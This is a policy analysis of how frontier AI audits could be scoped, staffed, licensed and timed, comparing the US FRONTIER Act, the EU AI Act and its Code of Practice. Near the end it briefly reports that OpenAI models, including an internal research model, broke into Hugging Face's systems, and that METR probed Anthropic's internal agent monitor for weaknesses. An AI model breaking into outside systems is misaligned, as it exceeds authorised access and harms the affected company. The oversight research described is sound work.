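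Size is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford an audit, but a worse guide to which models are dangerous. The bill adds to this problem by requiring a developer to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. A developer that earned $4 billion and spent $30 billion in three years would have spent three times the top tier's threshold, but it would miss that tier because its revenue was $1 billion too low. No outsider would then have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A research company that spent the same $30 billion but sold only $40 million of services would miss both tiers and need no audit.

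Companies can look like this when they put research ahead of sales, as a company racing to build the most capable model it can might well do. Anthropic's proposal avoids the problem by covering a developer that passes *either* a revenue test or a spending test, so both of these imaginary companies would be covered.

Financial thresholds are relatively easy to verify, because companies already keep accounts that outside accountants check. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as AI spending. Training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation all count, but a company that buys a data centre for several purposes has some freedom in how much of the cost it assigns to AI. To stay below a threshold, a company could also delay revenue by a few months or move its AI work into a separate firm.

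The bill counts affiliates to prevent that last move, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only companies connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. Congress would probably want to fix that before passing the bill.

### Reach and type of use

A model of ordinary ability can do a lot of damage if millions of people rely on it. Selecting models for audit by their reach therefore suits harms that build up across many users, such as bias in hiring or errors in medical advice. It is poorly suited to catastrophic misuse, since one user with a sufficiently capable model may be enough to cause it. It also misses models that developers use only internally.

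The EU AI Act uses reach as one ground for designating a model. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it (Annex XIII, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer can keep this number down by selling through a few resellers, each of which counts as one customer. People who download a model with published weights may never register. The main evidence of a model's reach is the developer's customer records, which a regulator would have to request.

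The larger problem is that a model has no users before release, when the audit would take place. A regulator could rely on a forecast, or on the number of existing customers if the developer plans to switch them all to the new model on the first day. Otherwise, a model can qualify for an audit based on its reach only after release.

Type of use has a similar limitation, because the developer of a general-purpose AI model often doesn't know what its customers will build. China avoids this by regulating the service rather than the model. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring, apply to the product rather than the underlying model. Such categories are easy to check when a company advertises what its product does, but a company can describe its product vaguely, and customers can use it for other things.

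### How the EU classifies a model

The EU first asks whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or produce images or video from text, but this is only an indication. A model that took 10²⁴ operations but can only transcribe speech does not qualify, and neither does one that only plays chess. A model trained only on the genomes of viruses would probably fall outside too, however dangerous it was. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, since it covers only models "designed for generality of output".

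The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This total covers all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning.

**Notification.** The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. The developer of the large model in the example would therefore have to notify the Commission before that run began. It would report the expected number of operations to two significant figures and explain how it calculated that estimate. A developer whose estimate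 falls below the threshold has to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify.

**Rebuttal.** When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should provide benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards a model that needs safeguards as one that still carries the risk. The developer must comply with the stricter duties while the Commission considers its case. Before refusing, the Commission shows the developer a draft of the decision and lets it respond. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

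The comparison with "the most advanced models" makes a rebuttal easier as the field advances. A model that is among the best today may be ordinary in two years, but it will be just as able to help someone build a weapon. The Commission says it has no fixed level of capability in mind. That keeps the category small, but for catastrophic misuse, a fixed level of danger would make more sense than a ranking.

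**Designation.** The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, some of which appear in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used for training, which the Commission may also estimate from the cost, duration or energy use of training. They also include the types of input and output (such as biological sequences), benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of business and other users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, so a model does not have to meet all of them.

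The EU could use designation to reach the small distilled model, if someone noticed it in time. The stricter duties that come with designation begin only when the European Commission tells the developer of the decision, which could be long after release. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Autonomy and tools matter most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as only preliminary.

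**Changing the threshold.** The Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes specified details without a new law. It can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators alongside compute. A separate power lets it update the designation criteria.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The changes include later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but they did not change the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026 and labels amended passages,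 still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations and marks no change. The page for Article 52, on notification and designation, marks none either.

**Modified models.** Anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run starts, whether before or after release, counts as work on the same model. This stops a developer from splitting training into stages and calling each one a new model. The Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it unclear whether a model is new, so if a developer distils its own covered model, the smaller version may count as part of the larger one.

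A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the large model in the example. Another company could therefore use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to improve that model and stay below the indicative threshold, even though this is three times the compute at which a new model falls under the presumption. If the company didn't know the original total and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would drop to a third of 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth as high.

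The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this high threshold leaves out most fine-tuning, which protects small companies that adapt models to their own needs. But removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's capability or risk, so the Commission could still act against a dangerous modification that uses little compute, though a company that read only the rule of thumb would not expect this.

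### The "similarly safe" exemption

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, further narrows which models need outside testing. A developer that signs the code normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

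A reference model must either have reached the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer can use another company's model as its reference if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

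The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

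This exemption sensibly saves auditors from examining a cheaper version of a model they have already tested. It would rarely excuse a developer's most capable new model, which should score higher than its predecessors. But a reference model that was on the market before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation, so a new model could avoid evaluation by resembling one that also avoided it. The developer also decides which small gains don't matter, and these can add up over several releases. A mandatory scheme could keep the exemption and fix both problems by accepting only reference models that outsiders have tested and having an auditor confirm the comparison.

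### How fixed lines age

As technology improves, a compute threshold becomes worse at identifying which models need an audit. Large training runs become cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, including ordinary ones. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute, so some capable models fall below it.

The EU is already facing the first problem. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page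 describes the threshold as "currently under review".

Raising the threshold would remove ordinary models from the category, but it would make the second problem worse. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons the threshold may need to change.

How soon a compute threshold goes out of date depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the training compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. If the compute needed fell by 90% each year, the same drop would take one year.

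The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because it would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years. At the invented threefold rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold between reviews. The bill requires the official to consider advances in efficiency, even though those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a dangerous ability came to need less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

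The one-way rule is understandable because it assures small companies that an official can't extend expensive duties to them without a vote in Congress. A better compromise would let the regulator lower the compute threshold but not change the financial thresholds, so that the law could keep up with the technology without covering small companies. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold in either direction, which is better in principle, but it has not done so so far.

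### Matching the depth of the audit to the model

A regulator can use training compute to identify early which models to examine, but capability is a better guide to how thorough the examination should be. In a workable scheme, developers would notify the regulator of every model above a fairly low compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and run a published set of quick tests for dangerous abilities. The results would determine what kind of outside examination the model needed.

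| Category | Which models fall in it | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | Above the compute line, with low scores on every screening test | The regulator repeats the tests on a random sample |
| Similar | A variant that scores no higher than a fully audited model and has equally strong safeguards | An auditor confirms the comparison |
| High-capability | Above a set score in at least one area of risk | A full audit, including whether the safeguards are adequate |
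| Unknown | Far more training compute than any audited model, or screening results that the regulator doesn't trust | A full audit until the evidence supports a lower category |

No existing law or bill works quite like this, although each part has a precedent in the EU rules or the executive order. The regulator would also need the power to designate models below the compute threshold, so that it could cover a distilled model with dangerous abilities. A company's financial size would determine who pays for the yearly check on its procedures. A high-capability model would need an audit regardless of the company's size, because a small developer's model can do as much harm as a large one's. A public fund could help companies that could not afford the cost.

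The scheme would rely heavily on cutoff scores in the screening tests, and the available tests are imperfect. Setting the cutoffs low at first would send too many models to full audits, which is expensive but easier to correct than sending too few. The regulator could raise the cutoffs as auditors learned which results predict real danger.

**Open-weight models** need stricter treatment than their compute alone would suggest. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model, and no regulator can recall it. The model's category should therefore depend on what it can do without its safeguards. The EU exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but the exemption ends when a model has systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act names the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", provided that the change calls for a new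 assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would then have to publish a new report on the model. If a developer first offers a model only through its own servers and later publishes the weights, a tiered scheme should also require a review of the model's category.

Deciding which **modified models** to audit is harder because thousands of people may adapt a popular open-weight model. A rule based only on compute would miss the low-compute changes that matter most. A better rule would cover any company that publicly releases a modified model after removing its safeguards or raising a dangerous ability above the score that triggers a full audit. It would not apply to companies that only adapt a model to handle their own paperwork. Regulators would still miss anonymous individuals who release modified models, which is another reason to test the original on the assumption that someone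 will modify it.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about who is responsible. It adds the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning to the compute used in the "original training run". If that run can be someone else's, a start-up that lightly adjusted a large open-weight model could count as a frontier developer. The financial tests would exempt most such start-ups from an audit, but the bill would still require them to publish a report at release.

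**Models in internal use** can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns companies not to assume that the EU's AI Act does not cover models they use only internally.

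The law on models used only inside a company is unsettled. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But the European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a paid service could therefore fall under the Act even if no customer uses it directly, while a pure research model might not. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly extend the licensed organisations' assessments to very large developers' internal use, and would generally require large developers to send the government a summary of internal risks at least every three months.

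A tiered scheme should apply the same screening tests to models that stay inside the company, but it needs a different trigger because these models have no release date. The developer could run the tests before it first lets the model act on internet-connected systems or gives it a substantial part in building the next model. A model that scored in the high-capability category would then need an outside audit even if the company never planned to sell it.

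## Choosing, licensing and paying the auditors

Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that included a promise to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check their safety controls. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

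Under the accord, each company will choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from the accreditation she recommends. But a mandatory scheme would have the same gap unless the law specified who may audit, who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what happens to auditors that make mistakes.

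### Who hires the auditor

Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, **the developer hires a private auditor**. This is quick to set up, and private firms can pay enough to attract specialists, but the developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says many assessors are small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. It calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable".

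The small number of developers makes this dependence hard to avoid. The international ethics code for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened when one listed client supplies more than 15% of its fees for two years running. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15%, but only six companies signed the accord. A firm that audited all six and nobody else would therefore exceed the limit. It would need other income, and the obvious source is advising AI companies, which creates another conflict of interest.

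Some outside testers already design tests in specialised fields for developers or provide extra staff in busy periods, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. This is useful, but a firm that designed a developer's virus tests should not audit those tests a few months later.

Alternatively, **the regulator could assign a private auditor** and pay it from a levy on all covered developers. A developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as one that also works for a rival, but would have no other say in the choice. The best evidence for this arrangement comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was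 59%.

The researchers then had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much the payment method alone contributed. Measuring soot is also far easier than judging an AI model's safeguards, so a false report on a model would be harder to catch.

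**A public institute** could do the audits instead. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, don't rely on developers' fees and can use classified information, but they depend on politicians. Both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name in 2025 as their priorities moved towards security. A government may also be buying a company's models, or seeking its investment, while its institute tests them.

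| | Hired by the developer | Assigned by the regulator, paid from a levy | Public institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because the developer can switch auditors | Better, though the auditor now has to please the regulator | No dependence on developers' money, but exposed to politics |
| Skill | Can pay for specialists, but a developer may prefer a lenient firm | The same firms, if the regulator can tell which are good | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks; public pay makes hiring harder |
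| Classified knowledge | Only with security clearances | Only with clearances, which the regulator can help arrange | Direct |
| Capacity | Grows with demand | Grows with the levy | Grows with the public budget |

Assigning auditors to companies looks like the best default, with a public institute running the tests that need classified knowledge. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't settle on one approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding.

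*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body would stop a single developer from picking its own examiner, but if the developers controlled its board and budget, they could still weaken the tests together.

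### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The U.S. House bill would require the very largest developers to retain independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for licensing IVOs, and expert panels on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

An applicant would submit a plan stating which benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also list any subcontractors and the technical qualifications of everyone who would carry out assessments. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the assessed models reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An official who took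 this wording literally would license nobody, because no auditor can ensure that result when the developer builds the model and decides whether to follow the auditor's advice.

The applicant must also demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and the rules must require it to report its sources of funding and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Yet an IVO would depend on fees from the developers that hire it. The rules would therefore need to specify how much of its income may come from one developer and whether its staff may own shares in AI companies.

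Like the Illinois law, the bill bans financial ties and payment by result for the separate yearly compliance audit, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. The compliance auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence.

An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, such as a laboratory that can test whether a model helps users make chemical weapons. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report. Subcontracting would let a small firm take on a broad assessment. The IVO would still need enough expertise to recognize poor work by a subcontractor.

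The duty to retain an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room to take on a client. Developers would therefore not have to hire an auditor before one was available, but an administration hostile to the scheme could stop it by never granting a licence. Congress would at least learn of this from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and would report to it every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. A fixed start date, with CAISI doing the assessments until private auditors are ready, would prevent an administration from stopping the scheme this way.

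### Immunity, revocation and the auditor's incentives

The bill would protect an IVO from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, if it held a licence at the time. People could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires the IVO to have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, without justification, and in disregard of a risk so obvious and so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

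Neither extreme carelessness nor any amount of property damage would meet this standard. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model and an attacker used it to destroy $5 billion of equipment without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers.

There is a decent argument for giving auditors some protection from liability. A single catastrophe could cost far more than an auditor is worth, so few firms would enter the market if they had to bear the full loss. Liability can also make audits shallower. *Independent Evaluations*, published by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records one commenter's view that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance. An auditor worried about being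 sued would rather confirm that a company ran its virus test than judge whether the test was any good, which is the harder judgement IVOs exist to make.

The bill gives careful and careless auditors the same protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours that depend on following established best practices and don't leave a gap in liability. Congress could keep immunity for competent work but let victims sue for gross negligence, with damages capped at a fixed multiple of the auditor's fees. An insurer could cover a capped loss and would have its own reasons to check the auditor's work.

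With lawsuits largely ruled out, the threat of losing the licence has to do most of the work. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work
- a material change had compromised its independence
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- it had broken its other duties under the bill
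- a model it had verified failed to reach acceptable risk mitigation

An IVO could avoid the last of these only by showing that it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate fix, and been ignored by the developer.

That exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to report too many. An auditor that listed 200 conceivable weaknesses and recommended a fix for each would be less likely to lose its licence than one that correctly identified the three that mattered. IVOs might also turn away the developers with the riskiest models, who need assessment most. Even a careful auditor could lose its licence over a failure that nobody could have foreseen, so officials might hesitate to make the finding, especially if there were only two or three IVOs and revoking one licence would leave several developers without an assessor. Officials would find suspensions and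 fines easier to use.

The threat of revocation is also weak if only a disaster would expose a bad assessment. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $50 million in future profit and one client brings in $4 million a year. If softening a damaging finding raises the IVO's chance of keeping that client by five percentage points, doing so is worth $200,000. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of losing the licence is only $50,000, so the IVO has a financial incentive to soften the finding.

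Now suppose a second IVO repeats one assessment in ten and would notice the softened finding half the time. The chance of being caught rises to 5%, and the expected cost to $2.5 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why routine checking matters more than severe punishment after a rare event. The bill would let the Under Secretary order repeat assessments at any time, but it does not require any particular number.

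### When a developer says it can find nobody

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has no licensing system for evaluators. Developers that sign it choose their own outside evaluators, who must have significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models. Evaluators must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any confidential material they see. None of these criteria limits how much of an evaluator's income can come from the developer.

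A developer may go ahead without an outside evaluator if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator.

The excuse that no qualified evaluator could be found was reasonable when the field was new, but it is easy to abuse. A developer could offer a low fee and two weeks of access in its public call, then truthfully report that no qualified firm had applied. Having to allow for "extra uncertainty" also places little burden on the developer, because it decides how much that uncertainty matters. Under a mandatory scheme, the regulator should see the terms on offer and be able to suggest an evaluator before accepting that none exists.

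interface wants the EU and its member states to enlarge the supply through competitions and grants, and to build up government evaluators too. That would make the excuse harder to use.

### What Enron and the 737 MAX teach

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* uses Arthur Andersen's conflict of interest at Enron to argue for stricter rules on AI assessors. Andersen audited the energy company while also working for it as a consultant. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

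Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The partner in charge must rotate off after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. A committee of independent board members, rather than the managers, hires and pays the auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, can bar them from auditing listed companies, and is funded largely by a levy on those companies.

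Most of this would transfer easily to AI, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. But Sarbanes-Oxley still lets companies pay their own auditors, which is riskier in AI. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. Accountants also follow detailed common standards, so an inspector can show that an audit fell short. AI auditors have few such standards, so a weak audit is harder to prove.

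Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator relying on the company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed selected Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Many of the FAA officials involved did not know how powerful the software had become. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

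A House committee later published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do the work and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with it.

An IVO would be a separate organisation, so its staff would not answer to the developer's managers. The case is more relevant to auditors who work inside the company, as California's proposed Assure Act would have them do. Their employer, pay and careers would need to be outside the developer's control. The case is also a warning to regulators that accept auditors' reports without keeping enough experts to question them.

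The comparison with aviation fails in two ways. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but no American law requires approval of an AI model. Engineers could also trace both crashes to a known mechanism within months. Nobody can yet explain a large model's behaviour in comparable detail, so an AI auditor could do everything right and still miss the fault.

### Who can do the work in 2026

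Very few organisations have examined a leading developer's models in depth, including research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Far more firms sell checks on ordinary business uses of AI. A British government survey counted 524 suppliers in the UK in 2024, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans to support that market. Most of those firms have never tested whether a model could help someone misuse a pathogen. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) finds the field fragmented and its work largely ad hoc.

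Desai divides the skills an audit needs between two professions. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers use them, while assurance firms know how to examine records and internal controls. Neither is automatically qualified to do the other's job, so a full audit will usually need a team drawn from both.

Public bodies have few staff for the work they might have to do. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, compared with 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit. Nobody has published a reliable total for the private auditors.

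The number of auditors needed is probably manageable. Suppose six developers each release four important models a year, and each audit takes eight people six weeks. That comes to 1,152 person-weeks, or roughly 26 full-time auditors working 44 weeks a year. Repeat checks, yearly compliance audits and reviews of internal models might triple the number to about 80. Finding suitable people is harder. Together they must understand biology, cyberattacks, AI training and corporate records. Some must hold security clearances, and none should have worked recently for the developer they are auditing. Enough of them must also be available at the same time if two companies launch at once.

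Conflicts of interest narrow the pool further. Miles Brundage, who leads an institute that promotes AI auditing, used to work at OpenAI, and so did METR's founder, Beth Barnes. A long ban on former employees would exclude some of the people best able to understand what a developer shows them. A sensible rule would bar former employees from auditing their old employer for a year or two, or longer if they still hold its shares. It would let them audit its competitors.

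Auditors' independence can depend on money as well as careers. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, written by someone at Redwood, says that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's existence. Groups like these can be blunt without risking their survival, but donors may not want to pay for dozens of compulsory audits a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work from the audits it recommends. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid with so few experts, so the paper is best read as informed advice from interested parties.

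Lawmakers can also waste auditors' capacity by requiring the wrong audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed much about how employers behave. Licensed, independent and well-paid auditors would not have fixed that, because the law required too little.

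## Setting when the audit takes place and what it covers

An audit law can require auditors to examine each new model before its public release, or to review the company at set intervals, along with whatever it has built since the last review. American audit laws and bills mostly use set intervals, while the EU's Code of Practice and the US executive order base the timing on a model's release.

### What each approach misses

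Requiring an audit before each release lets the auditor examine the right model while the developer can still fix it. But developers keep changing models after release by connecting them to new tools, adjusting filters or letting them work for longer without supervision. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The security of a company's data centres and the habits of its safety staff don't change with each model, so checking them before every release wastes time. The rule also misses models that a company keeps for its own use.

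Audits on a fixed schedule work well for matters that change slowly, but a new model may be public for months before the next report. If releases fall at random between reports, the average wait is half the interval, or six months for a yearly audit and 60 days for one every 120 days. A developer that knows the date can also tidy up beforehand. Unannounced assessments, held when the evaluator chooses, would make that harder, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the options.

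Lawmakers could require more frequent audits, but each one takes time from the people who run the safety work. Every audit involves interviews, document requests and follow-up on fixes (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025). A full audit every month could leave a safety team with little time for its other work.

Brundage and colleagues would combine the two rules. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, carry out extra reviews after major changes, and use software to monitor the parts that change fastest, such as how the model responds to customers' programs. This is more sensible than applying one rule to everything, though it needs a clear list of the changes that trigger an extra review.

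### How the intervals compare

| Instrument | Legal status | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | In effect; voluntary for developers | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of safeguards | Bill | At least every six months |
| Massachusetts evaluations | Passed by the state Senate; not law | At least every 120 days |
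| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Yearly |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with an Act in force | Full risk assessment before release; updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months |

A shorter interval does not make for a stricter audit, because these examinations differ so much in content.

The FRONTIER Act would allow at most six months between assessments of safeguards. Within that limit, the U.S. House of Representatives text leaves the frequency to the licensed auditor's professional judgment, based on how severe the risks are and how quickly they change. An auditor could decide to report before every major launch. The developer would not have to wait for the report, but launching a week before one was due would be awkward.

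The European Code spreads assessment over a model's life. Before the full assessment, developers that sign the Code run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development. A developer acting in good faith can send the AI Office an interim report by the release date and the full report up to 15 business days later, so officials may not see the details until three weeks after release.

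A May draft of the American order allowed the government a window of up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump abandoned that draft and in June signed a version with a maximum of 30 days, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still be taking part.

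Even so, the public may wait longer than 30 days because trusted partners get the model first. Companies that decline to take part may find it harder to win government contracts, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The first audits inside AI companies suggest that 30 days is enough for a narrow question. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. At OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site investigating how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, but they needed six. Even then, they could not question the model involved or get some of the data directly, and they had to hand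 much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues report.

A fixed audit period lets both sides plan their staff and rooms, but it can discourage an auditor from following up something unexpected in the last week. An open-ended audit avoids that problem, but the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. A reasonable compromise would be a 30-day window that the auditor can extend once, for a stated reason and up to a fixed limit. The window should start when the auditor's access works, because a developer could otherwise use up half of it setting up accounts.

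### The executive order's window since August 2026

The administration was influencing model releases before the framework existed. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By then, Anthropic had revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a Commerce Department directive. OpenAI accepted a limited rollout as a short-term step and, in a statement quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*, asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

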